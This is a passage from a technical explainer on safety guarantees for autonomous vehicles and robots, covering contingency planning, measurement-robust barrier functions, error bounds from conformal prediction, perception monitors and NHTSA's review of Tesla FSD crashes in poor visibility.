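Suppose a driver is waiting in a side road 18 metres ahead and may pull out. The car is travelling at 10 m/s, with the same brakes and delay as in the van example, and in one second its software will be able to determine whether the driver is pulling out. The best plan is to continue at 10 m/s if the driver waits, but the car must stop before the junction if the driver pulls out. The car can't rely on a separate plan for each case, because the two plans require different actions during the first second, before the software can determine which case applies.

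If the car keeps its speed for that second, it will be 8 metres from the junction but need 15.5 metres to stop. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead, it will be travelling at 7.5 m/s with just enough room to stop. If the driver then waits, the car can accelerate again at 2 m/s², and will have lost only about 0.3 seconds.

Zheng and colleagues write the requirement for a shared first stretch as a constraint, which in slightly simplified notation is

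u(b, k) = u(b′, k) for every k < τ(b, b′).

Here u(b, k) is the command at step k in the plan for future b, and τ(b, b′) is the first step at which the system has enough information to tell futures b and b′ apart. Before that step, the plans for both futures must contain the same commands. Each branch may have a weight, such as the estimated probability that the driver will pull out. The weights affect which plan the software selects, but every branch must be safe, however unlikely it is.

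In the same notation, the terminal condition mentioned earlier is

x(b, N) ∈ X_inv(σ) for every b.

Here x(b, N) is the car's state at the last step of branch b, σ is the situation at that step, such as a blocked junction, and X_inv(σ) is a control-invariant set for that situation. A car stopped in front of the blocked junction meets the condition, but one 3 metres away and still moving towards it at 8 m/s does not, even if the plan ends before the collision.

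A reactive filter can keep the car in a control-invariant set only if the car is already in that set when the situation becomes clear. Proactive planning ensures that it will be, whichever future in the tree turns out to be real. Pek and Althoff's method can be seen as a tree whose shared part is the verified stretch, followed by one branch for continuing and another for the fail-safe path.

The car executes only the first command before the software builds a new tree from the latest observations, and that tree might have no solution. *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the shared stretch makes it hard to prove that a solution will always exist. Its probabilistic safety result for contingency planning holds only as long as the software keeps finding one. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning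 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) solves the problem by reusing the previous emergency path. The software drops the step the car has just completed and uses the rest for both branches. Identical branches automatically satisfy the shared-action constraint, so at least one permissible plan always exists under the paper's assumptions.

### When the guarantee fails

Pek and Althoff guarantee that their car will not cause a collision as long as everyone else behaves lawfully. If a collision happens anyway, they say it will be possible to prove that someone else broke the rules. Like RSS, their method does not account for people who break the law. Pek's rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing vehicles, so software that applied them strictly would not have accounted for the girl in Santa Monica.

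In one of the Munich recordings, a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then suddenly crosses the road. The simulated car avoided him because Pek had removed the no-crossing rule before the man stepped off the pavement. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to remove such rules, but the man's safety would then depend on that module being right. The software can also adjust its predictions for someone who is already breaking a rule, though by then it may be too late for the car to stop.

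A contingency plan can also fail when the tree omits what actually happens, because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers only the futures in the tree. For example, if one branch has another driver waiting and a second has that driver pulling out and clearing the junction, the tree doesn't cover the driver stalling across the lane. Reachable sets are less vulnerable to such omissions because a single set covers every lawful movement, but they leave the car less room.

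Branching too early is also dangerous. *RACP* (2024) warns that a planner may choose the wrong branch and cause a collision if it misjudges when it will be able to tell futures apart. In the side-road example, suppose that after one second the software wrongly classifies the driver as waiting. If the car holds 7.5 m/s and the software detects the error half a second later, the car will reach the junction at about 20 km/h.

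Missed computing deadlines are less of a problem for Pek's design than for the test drone whose fallback controller ran too late. If a result arrives late, the software discards it and the car follows the path it has already stored. On the Munich drives, predicting the traffic and planning a fail-safe path together took about 36 milliseconds on average. Pek proposes keeping the stored path in a redundant memory in case the main computer fails. The car still needs working hardware to read that path and steer along it on time, and the predictions must allow for computing delay.

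A stored path doesn't help with a road user the system has failed to detect. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view, and Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception within the line of sight. If a pedestrian steps out from behind the van and the detector misses her, the software treats the ground where she is standing as visible and empty. It therefore also removes the hypothetical pedestrian that might have made the car slow down. Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the assumed field of view slightly, so that the software treats the edges as hidden. That could help with someone who is just emerging, but not with someone the detector misses in plain view.

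## How can a guarantee allow for measurement error?

Engineers can often put a limit on how far off a position estimate may be, even when they don't know the direction. A guarantee can then cover the vehicle's true position as well as the estimated one. A filter that ignores the error can fail like the monitor in the two-car example, which classified a dangerous gap as safe.

In the earlier example, a robot has to stay at least a metre from a wall and can change speed instantly. With γ = 0.2, the filter limits its speed towards the wall to 0.4(x − 1) m/s, where x is the distance in metres. The robot starts 3 metres away, its controller always proposes 1.5 m/s, and its sensor always overstates the distance by 0.4 metres.

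| Time | Estimated distance | True distance | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.40 m | 3.00 m | 0.96 m/s |
| 2 s | 1.98 m | 1.58 m | 0.39 m/s |
| 4 s | 1.40 m | 1.00 m | 0.16 m/s |
| 6 s | 1.16 m | 0.76 m | 0.07 m/s |
| 10 s | 1.03 m | 0.63 m | 0.01 m/s |

The estimated distance never falls below a metre. The true distance does so just after four seconds, and settles near 0.6 metres.

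In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues produced the same failure on a real Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. The Segway estimated its position with a camera and had to stay within 2 metres of a reference point while its operator drove it forward at 1 m/s. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar failure in simulation, with an error that always makes the safety margin look larger than it is.

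### Adding a term for the error

The barrier condition given earlier compares one time step with the next. In continuous time, it limits how fast the barrier function B(x) may fall. The rate of change of B has two parts, p(x) + q(x)u, where p(x) is the rate with no command and q(x)u is the effect of command u. If the filter has the exact state, it requires

p(x) + q(x)u + kB(x) ≥ 0,

where k is a positive constant. B may then fall quickly far from the edge of the permitted region, but not at all on the edge itself.

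Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, evaluate the condition at the estimated state x̂ and subtract a term for the largest possible error, ε:

p(x̂) + q(x̂)u + kB(x̂) − ε(L_p + L_B + L_q‖u‖) ≥ 0.

L_p, L_B and L_q are the most that p, kB and q can change when the state changes by one unit. The true state is at most ε from the estimate, so the left side of the original condition can be lower at the true state than at the estimate by at most the amount subtracted. If the estimate meets the condition even after that subtraction, the true state meets the original condition.

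For the robot and the wall, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.4(x̂ − 1 − ε). With ε = 0.4, the limit moves from 1 metre to 1.4 metres. At an estimated distance of 3.4 metres, the permitted speed falls from 0.96 to 0.8 m/s. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.4 metres, the robot now settles a metre from the wall. If the sensor understates it by 0.4 metres, the robot stops 1.8 metres away, so the guarantee can leave up to 80 centimetres of floor unused.

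The term also grows with the size of the command, because in many systems the effect of a command depends on the state. A large command based on a poor estimate can therefore do more harm than a small one.

Cosner and colleagues set ε to 0.4 metres on the Segway, and the filter kept both the estimated and the true position within the limit. It computed a new command 250 times a second, so the extra term does not make the filter too slow for real hardware.

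The proof depends on numbers that are hard to obtain. Both research teams estimated some of the L values by sampling states and taking the steepest slope they found, which may miss a steeper one between samples. In one of Dean and colleagues' simulations, the Segway estimated its state from camera images, and the filter allowed for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error during the run was 0.201, so the theorem no longer strictly applied, although the Segway stayed safe.

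### A command that suits every possible state

The error term can rule out every command even when a safe one exists. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give an example with a single quantity x that must stay between −1 and 1. The estimate is 1, and the true value lies somewhere between 0.95 and 1.05. With the error term, the condition requires a command of size less than zero, which is impossible. Yet u = 2 meets the original condition at every possible value. The total in the last column must not be negative:

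| True value of x | p + kB, without a command | Effect of u = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.459 | −0.371 | 0.088 |
| 1.00 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 1.05 | −0.103 | 0.431 | 0.328 |

At x = 1.05, the system needs the command to help, and it does. At x = 0.95, the command does harm, but the margin is large enough to absorb it. A method that treats the two columns separately finds no solution, because it has to combine the worst margin with the worst effect, even though they can't occur at the same value of x.

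A set-based filter avoids this by testing the same command against every state the system might be in:

p(s) + q(s)u + kB(s) ≥ 0 for every state s within ε of x̂.

Dean and colleagues had already stated a condition of this kind, but considered it hard to check and used the error term as a practical substitute. The condition is difficult to check because there are infinitely many states to test. Tan and colleagues plot each state's values of q and p + kB as a point and enclose all the points in the smallest shape without dents. They prove that testing the whole shape, instead of only the plotted points, rules out no extra commands. If the shape has flat sides, a command that passes at the corners passes everywhere inside, so only the corners need testing and the problem is small enough to solve during operation.

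Set-based filters have trouble when different possible states require opposite commands. If a drone is flying straight at a pillar and its sideways position is uncertain, steering left is correct for some of its possible positions and wrong for others. The filter may slow the drone down or leave it hovering, because no sideways command works for all of those positions.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, propose a compromise. Their filter takes the worst case only for the part of the condition that the command can't affect, and uses the estimate for the rest:

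(lowest value of p(s) + kB(s) over all possible states s) + q(x̂)u ≥ 0.

The drone can then commit to one side of the pillar. The condition alone does not guarantee safety, because the command may have a different effect at the true state. But after the filter selects a command, the software can calculate how much worse that effect could be and check whether enough margin remains.

They also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation. They first trained it to imitate the calculation, then trained it further in simulation, with penalties for collisions and unnecessary changes to the controller's commands. The table gives results for 1,000 simulated drone flights per filter, at an error setting of 0.3. The filters with fixed constants come from *Safety Under State Uncertainty* and use a hand-tuned error term.

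| Filter | Collided | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed constants of 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed constants of 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Set-based (Tan and colleagues) | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case without the command | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

In this test, the set-based filter was safe and rarely got stuck, so its main drawback was computing time. The comparison leaves out Dean and colleagues' filter, which Rober and colleagues say may be impossible to construct when errors are large.

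The researchers then tested the learned filter on a four-legged robot walking between two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. It collided in three of ten trials with an ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned one. With so few trials, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary filter about one time in ten even if the two filters were equally safe. The recorded paths are better evidence, since they show the robot hitting obstacles while its estimated position was clear of them. The learned filter has no formal guarantee and may leave too little margin in conditions unlike those in its training.

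### Following the error over time

A robot's position error changes over time. When the robot loses sight of its landmarks, the uncertainty in its position estimate grows every second, and a new measurement can shift the estimate suddenly. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes these changes in the game between controller and disturbance that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves.

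In their version, the state consists of the estimate and its uncertainty, as computed by the estimator. The estimate moves whenever a measurement differs from the estimator's prediction. That difference is partly random, but the calculation treats it as a second opponent that can choose the most harmful value within κ standard deviations. The calculation also enlarges the obstacle by κ standard deviations of the position error. For a position in two dimensions, the true position is outside the obstacle at any given moment with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−κ²/2), which is 98.9 per cent when κ = 3. This assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the estimator computes their spread correctly.

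Their main test is a simulated chase in which one vehicle tries to hold its course while another steers to hit it. They ran 7,500 five-second chases for each filter at each of three levels of starting uncertainty. Each cell gives results for low, medium and high uncertainty, in that order.

| Filter | Runs with a collision (%) | Runs in which the filter intervened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 / 28.0 / 25.4 | – |
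| Reachability, treating the estimate as exact | 30.4 / 26.9 / 24.3 | 22.8 / 21.1 / 19.7 |
| Same, with a fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 10.7 / 8.5 / 7.1 | 76.8 / 55.9 / 46.7 |
| Same, with a fixed margin for maximum uncertainty | 7.2 / 5.0 / 4.1 | 85.5 / 64.3 / 52.7 |
| Barrier function that includes the uncertainty | 7.7 / 5.2 / 3.8 | 76.1 / 60.6 / 51.4 |
| Estimation-aware reachability | 2.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 100.0 / 98.8 / 91.3 |

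The filter that treats the estimate as exact hardly helped, because it usually intervened after 1.4 to 1.8 seconds, when the pursuer was already too close. The estimation-aware filter intervened after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds on average. Even without a filter, there were fewer collisions when the starting uncertainty was greater, probably because the researchers started each chase just outside the estimation-aware filter's unsafe region, which grows with uncertainty.

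The filter interfered a great deal to achieve this safety. At low starting uncertainty, it intervened in every run, although more than two thirds of the runs would have ended without a collision even without the filter. Paudel and Borquez attribute this to the deliberately large sensor noise and the worst-case treatment of measurements. The runs also started only 0.3 metres from the filter's unsafe region, which probably contributed.

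A simple fixed margin looks better in two other simulations. In 2,000 runs each with a drone and a car, neither the estimation-aware filter with κ = 3 nor a fixed margin for maximum uncertainty had any collisions. The estimation-aware filter interfered less. The car measured its position from a beacon, and its position estimate became less certain as it drove away. The filter with the fixed margin was active 49 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the estimation-aware filter. A smaller fixed margin required less total steering correction than either, but led to three collisions in 2,000 runs.

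The state now has so many quantities that the researchers had to approximate the solution with a neural network. In a part of the chase problem that they could also solve on a grid, the network marked between 4 and 8.5 per cent of the unsafe region as safe. The 98.9 per cent figure is for an exact solution, so it does not fully apply to the trained network.

### Weighing the possibilities

Sometimes no action is safe in every possible state, but the system must still choose one. ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the one now on airliners, chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. Its designers computed a large table in advance. For each combination of quantities such as relative height, climb rates and time until the aircraft meet, the table gives the penalty for each piece of advice the system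 could issue. The penalty is large for a near-collision and small for an alert or a change of advice.

The table treats each state as exactly known. Uncertainty comes in during flight, when the tracking software produces several possible states s₁, s₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to one. The system then selects the advice a that minimises

w₁C(s₁, a) + w₂C(s₂, a) + …,

where C is the cost from the table.

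In this example with invented numbers, the cost is the chance of a collision. Another aircraft is approaching at almost the same height. The tracker gives a 90 per cent probability that it is slightly above and 10 per cent that it is slightly below.

| Advice | Collision risk if it is above | Collision risk if it is below | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Descend | 0.1% | 4% | 0.49% |
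| Climb | 4% | 0.1% | 3.61% |

A rule based only on the worst case would issue no advice, because the risk is then at most 2 per cent instead of 4. Weighing the possibilities by their likelihood favours descending, which cuts the risk to about a quarter of what it would be with no advice. But this result depends on the weights. If the aircraft is in fact equally likely to be above or below, descending carries a risk of 2.05 per cent, slightly more than doing nothing.

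A set-based filter needs only the limits of the error, but it may leave no action available. Weighing always produces an answer, and it can accept a small risk of collision to avoid frequent false alarms, but it can't guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart. It is still the more useful approach for a pilot who has to choose between climbing and descending, because a usually correct answer is better than none.

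### Changing what the controller sees

A filter can also correct the data a controller receives instead of the commands it issues. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two approaches for delivery drones whose satellite navigation is unreliable. In each simulation run, about 65 drones follow fixed routes and avoid each other only by changing speed. A program trained by trial and error with accurate positions chooses the speeds.

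The researchers then corrupted the positions by up to 60 metres and the speeds by up to 2 m/s, always in the way that best hid an approaching conflict. Both filters first compute the most dangerous situation consistent with the data, in which other drones are closer and approaching faster than they appear. The action filter uses a barrier function to test the program's command in that situation and replaces the command if necessary. The observation filter gives the program that situation as input and uses whatever command the program returns.

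The action filter made no measurable difference. With the observation filter, the average number of times per run that two drones came within 100 metres of each other fell from 0.24 to 0.02, which the paper reports as a 90 per cent reduction. At the highest level of corruption, it fell from 0.67 to 0.08, even though the errors were larger than the filter was designed to handle.

Zongo and Wei attribute this to the barrier function looking only one second ahead, while the program had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Overriding single commands disrupts those longer manoeuvres. The action filter was also at a disadvantage because it used a hand-written barrier function and could choose from only three commands: slow down, hold speed or speed up.

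The observation filter also has drawbacks. With accurate navigation, it raised close encounters from 0.02 to 0.08 per run because the program responded to dangers that weren't there. It offers no guarantee and depends on the program reacting well to situations that may never have occurred in training. Zongo and Wei suggest that action filtering may still suit regulators who require a proof. But proving that a command meets a condition is of little use if the condition is badly chosen. In their tests, the action filter almost always found a command that met its condition, yet the drones came too close about as often as without it.

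### Where the bound comes from

All these methods need information about the size of the error, and most need a firm limit on it. The most direct way to get a limit is to compare the estimates with more accurate measurements. Cosner and colleagues did this for the Segway with a motion-capture system, which tracks the vehicle using fixed cameras around a room. The resulting limit describes the errors they saw in the places where they tested.

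For a learned estimator, Dean and colleagues relate the limit to the amount of training data near the current state. In their simplified model,

error ≤ Lr + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance r of that state, L reflects how quickly the correct answer changes from one state to the next, and σ reflects the noise in the examples. With σ = 0.5 and 25 nearby examples, the second part is 0.1. Halving it takes 100 examples. They recommend collecting the most data where the filter can tolerate the least error, instead of spreading it evenly.

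*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses verification software to calculate, while the system is running, a limit on how far a neural network's estimate could shift if its input changed by up to a stated amount. A reachability filter then allows for every state within that limit. The limit covers both noise and deliberate attacks, provided they change the input by no more than the stated amount.

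Conformal prediction takes a statistical route and needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution:

1. Collect 1,000 cases in which the true state is known, and which the estimator did not use in training.
2. Calculate the estimator's error in each case.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 5 per cent failure level, multiply 1,001 by 0.95, which gives 950.95, and round up to 951.
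5. Use the 951st smallest error as the bound.

If a new case comes from the same source as the original 1,000, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the sorted list. The probability that its error is no larger than the 951st smallest of the original 1,000 is therefore at least 951/1,001, or just over 95 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure is an average over all cases. If nine tenths of driving is by day and one tenth by night, the bound could hold 99 per cent of the time by day and only 59 per cent by night, and still hold 95 per cent of the time overall.

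*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) allows for measurement error by calculating separate bounds for different situations. In its simulation, one robot follows another and has to keep it in view of its camera. Errors are largest and most dangerous near the edge of the image, so Suganda and Hu set failure levels of 1 per cent near the edge, 10 per cent further in and 45 per cent in the middle. The follower kept the leader in view in 95 of 100 runs. That fell to 73 runs with the strict bound everywhere, because the filter often had no permissible command, and to 4 with no allowance for error.

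### When the controller changes the view

The argument about 1,001 equally likely places fails if the new cases differ from the old ones, and a controller can cause that difference. For example, engineers might calibrate a drone's camera on flights that pass obstacles at 2 metres. The filter adds the resulting error bound to its safety margin, so the drone now passes at 3 metres. The camera measures distance less accurately from further away, so the old bound may be too small.

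Suganda and Hu state that calibration and operation must use the same controller, sensors, software, kind of environment and range of starting positions. But the final controller uses the bound, which doesn't exist until calibration is complete. Engineers can collect new data with the new controller and calibrate again, but this changes the bound and therefore the controller.

Adaptive versions adjust the bound during operation. For a 5 per cent failure level, the software might raise the bound by 1.9 centimetres whenever an error exceeds it and lower it by 0.1 centimetres whenever one doesn't. The bound then stays level only if one error in 20 exceeds it. After N frames with m failures, it has changed by 1.9m − 0.1(N − m) centimetres, so

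m/N = 0.05 + (change in the bound, in centimetres)/(2N).

If the bound has changed by 20 centimetres after 10,000 frames, the failure rate over those frames was within 0.1 percentage points of 5 per cent. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even if the controller changes the camera's view.

The adaptive method recovers the guarantee only as a long-run average, so failures may still cluster, for example in the few seconds when a car passes a school. The software also has to find out soon afterwards how large each error was. A car can sometimes do this by measuring the object again from closer up, but it gets no correction for a pedestrian it never detects.

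### From one frame to an hour

An error bound that holds with high probability in each camera frame can still fail many times over a whole journey. For example, a camera that takes 10 frames a second takes 36,000 in an hour. If the bound holds with a probability of 99.9 per cent in each frame, the expected number of failures in that hour is 36.

The simplest way to put an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure is to add up the chances of failure in each frame. This works whether or not the failures are related. After 10 seconds, or 100 frames, the total is 100 × 0.001, or 10 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent after 100 seconds and 3,600 per cent after an hour, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 100 per cent.

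The chance of an hour without a failure depends on how failures in different frames are related. If they were independent, it would be 0.999^36,000, or about 2 in 10 million billion. If a single cause, such as a badly mounted camera, made either every frame in a drive fail or none, it would be 99.9 per cent. Errors in neighbouring frames usually resemble each other, so the true chance lies between these two figures, but it can't be calculated from the guarantee for each frame alone.

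Making each frame more reliable takes a lot of calibration data. The failure probability per frame has to be about 1 in 3.6 million to bring the total for an hour down to 1 per cent. Conformal prediction would need nearly 3.6 million calibration cases to give any bound at that level, and neighbouring frames from one drive don't count as separate cases.

Engineers can instead calibrate on whole drives. They record the largest error in each of 1,000 one-hour drives and use the 951st smallest as the bound. It then holds throughout a new drive with at least 95 per cent probability, if that drive resembles the others. The drawback is that the bound is much larger, because it has to cover the worst moment of nearly every drive. Suganda and Hu use this approach within each of their three zones, but still have to add up the zones' failure levels of 1, 10 and 45 per cent. The total of 56 per cent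 means that they can guarantee success in only 44 per cent of runs, although they observed success in 95 per cent.

The gap arises partly because an error larger than the bound usually does no harm unless the robot is near a limit. Paudel and Borquez's results show a similar gap. At ten checks a second, a failure probability of 1.1 per cent per check adds up to about 55 per cent over a five-second chase, while at most 2.5 per cent of the simulated chases ended in a collision. Paudel and Borquez prove their result only for single moments and leave a guarantee for the whole run to later work. Without that guarantee, the low collision rates are known only for the conditions tested.

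This arithmetic is unnecessary if the error never exceeds a given limit. If the Segway's camera is never off by more than 0.4 metres, for example, the guarantee lasts as long as the Segway runs. A larger error ends the guarantee at once, and nothing in the filter's calculations shows that it has ended.

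## Can a system tell in time that its perception has failed?

Only a separate check can reveal an error larger than a filter allows for. A *perception monitor* is software that looks for signs that the sensors or the perception software have gone wrong. If it finds any, the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

A response to a perception problem can be both reactive and proactive. A car that slows down in fog reacts to a problem with its perception, but it slows before anyone knows whether the fog hides a stopped lorry.

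### What a monitor can compare

A monitor has to look for contradictions in the data the vehicle has, because it doesn't have the true positions of objects. If it did, the vehicle would use them.

An autonomous system can compare a new input with its training data. In a *deep ensemble*, engineers train several neural networks, for example five, on the same data from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to be similar for familiar inputs and different for unfamiliar ones, so the spread of the outputs measures uncertainty. Running five networks takes far more computing than running one. A method called SCOD reduces the computing needed by using a single network and comparing its response to the new input with a compressed record from training. Neither method checks whether the answer is right, and networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

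A monitor can also compare sensors with one another. If the radar reports something stationary 60 metres ahead and the camera reports an open road, at least one is wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which. This works best when the sensors fail for different reasons, as is also true of the three sensing systems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose.

A system can also check its perception by comparing successive frames. If the software has tracked a pedestrian for half a minute and she is missing from the next frame, either something is blocking her from view or the software has lost track of her.

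Finally, a monitor can compare a prediction with what happens next. If the wheels are turning at 20 mph and the car is barely moving, something is wrong, whatever the cause. This comparison can catch errors that nobody anticipated, but it is slow, because the car has to act on a mistake before the result can reveal it.

### How early must the alarm come?

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a perception failure to the alarm. A *missed alarm* is a failure that the monitor doesn't report. For safety purposes, an alarm that comes too late to help also counts as missed. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong.

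Suppose low sun blinds a car's camera when a stationary vehicle is a distance d ahead. The earlier stopping formula applies, with the delay split into two parts: t_m until the monitor raises the alarm, and t_f until the fallback begins to brake. At speed v and deceleration a, the car stops in time only if

v(t_m + t_f) + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

The longest acceptable detection delay is therefore d/v − t_f − v/(2a). The table assumes a distance of 100 metres and braking at 6 m/s². It also assumes that braking begins after 0.5 seconds with an automatic fallback, and after 2.5 seconds with a person who has to notice a warning, look up and understand the scene.

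| Speed | Longest detection delay, automatic braking | Longest detection delay, human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 4.9 s | 2.9 s |
| 72 km/h | 2.8 s | 0.8 s |
| 90 km/h | 1.4 s | Too late already |
| 108 km/h | 0.3 s | Too late already |

At 90 km/h, even a monitor with no delay could not help a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond. The car would have had to slow down before the sun blinded the camera.

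Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more delay. A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly raises the alarm in 1 per cent of checks produces 360 false alarms an hour, too many for passengers to tolerate. If it needs three positive checks in a row, and the mistakes are independent, the rate falls to about one false alarm in 28 hours. In practice the mistakes are not independent, since a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Waiting for two more checks also adds 0.2 seconds, which hardly matters in town but uses up most of the time available at 108 km/h. Real failures become harder to catch too, because a monitor that detects a failure in 80 per cent of checks would detect it in all of the first three only about half the time.

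Another approach is to respond only to failures that make the situation sufficiently more dangerous. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), when a failure is identified, the software constructs a plausible version of the real scene and estimates how much more dangerous it is than the perceived one. It triggers a safety manoeuvre only if, at a chosen level of confidence, this added risk is above a threshold. The vehicle would then brake for a missed car in its own lane but might not for one in a side street. The method doesn't address failures that the monitor never identifies.

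### Widening the margin by degrees

Many designs switch abruptly from normal driving to a fallback when the monitor signals a fault. Zheng and colleagues point out that these designs typically assume faults are detected instantly. If a lens slowly mists over, a system with a single threshold will either switch late or switch repeatedly between the two modes. They also consider all-or-nothing fallbacks too conservative at motorway speeds.

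Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, instead let the safety margin grow with the uncertainty score. Their filter is the measurement-robust barrier function described earlier, but its error limit ε changes with every input:

ε = (largest ratio of error to score in the calibration data) × (current score).

Suppose the largest ratio is 4 centimetres of error per point. A familiar input with a score of 5 gives a margin of 20 centimetres, and an unfamiliar one with a score of 50 gives a margin of 2 metres. (The real system calculates separate ratios for distance and direction and combines them.)

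Yun and Azizan tested the filter on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. They trained its perception network only on round obstacles up to half a metre in radius. With an ordinary barrier function, the car did not hit any round obstacles. The car then had to get past squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. The table gives the results for these unfamiliar shapes, with 1,000 runs per filter.

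| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive margin with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive margin with deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The deep ensemble was the better detector. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar input, it scored the unfamiliar one higher 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for SCOD. But its scores rose so steeply for unfamiliar shapes that the margin left the car no way past in two thirds of the runs. Good detection therefore doesn't show that a monitor will be useful in a vehicle, because how the vehicle uses the scores matters at least as much.

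In a second simulation, a four-legged robot used a camera. The training scenes had high contrast and a sphere as the obstacle, while the test scenes imitated dense fog and had a cube. With the ordinary filter, the robot collided in 2 of 100 trials in the familiar scenes and 97 of 100 in the fog. With either adaptive filter, it had no collisions in the fog. This is limited evidence of the filters' value, because the robot had no goal to reach and its controller was designed to make it crash, so a robot that stayed still would have done just as well.

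Neither experiment compared the adaptive margin with a large fixed one, so they don't show how much adapting the margin contributes. Both used a single stationary obstacle and no real robot. The error could also exceed the margin. With SCOD, the range around the estimated distance contained the true distance only about 21 per cent of the time. Yun and Azizan say that high coverage was not their aim, and they describe the safety assurances as empirical. When no command met the filter's condition, the filter could break it at a heavy penalty.

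### Confident and wrong

An adaptive margin is only as reliable as the score used to set it. If the score stays at 5 when the estimate is off by 2 metres, the margin in the example stays at 20 centimetres.

In some of Yun and Azizan's calibration cases, the network was nearly certain but still made a noticeable error. Dividing an error by a score close to zero gives a huge ratio, which would make every margin huge, so they left out cases with scores far from the average. When they kept nearly all of these cases, the car with SCOD reached its goal in 28.3 per cent of runs instead of 96.1 per cent, and got stuck in the rest. They openly give a practical reason for the filtering, but the 96.1 per cent result depends on discarding the cases that show the score can't always be trusted.

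*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, defines a *silent failure* as one in which a system authorises an action that the true situation does not permit, or for which the evidence is too weak. The software keeps running and no error message appears. A robot that relies on an outdated map to drive down an aisle has failed silently even if the aisle turns out to be clear, because its evidence was too weak.

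In Or's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s reacts in 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 20 centimetres, so it needs 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95 metres of clear floor. If an occlusion leaves only 0.8 metres that it can rely on, it should not proceed. This check depends on the robot having the correct figure for the reliable distance. If its map shows 3 metres of clear floor and nothing marks the map as out of date, the same check approves the movement.

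### Nine Tesla crashes

The main field evidence on perception monitors comes from a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its perception system and relying only on cameras. It also introduced software to detect when glare, fog or dust was impairing the cameras and to warn the driver.

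NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that by 18 March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

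The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Model Y using FSD was travelling at high speed in sun glare when it hit a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. Her family and Tesla have since settled a lawsuit on undisclosed terms.

Tesla reported the crash to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning that still came too late, so by this analysis the update would have prevented at most three. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

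The nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because investigators selected them for poor visibility and because something had gone wrong. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the software gave a timely warning. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes these limits could have led to under-reporting.

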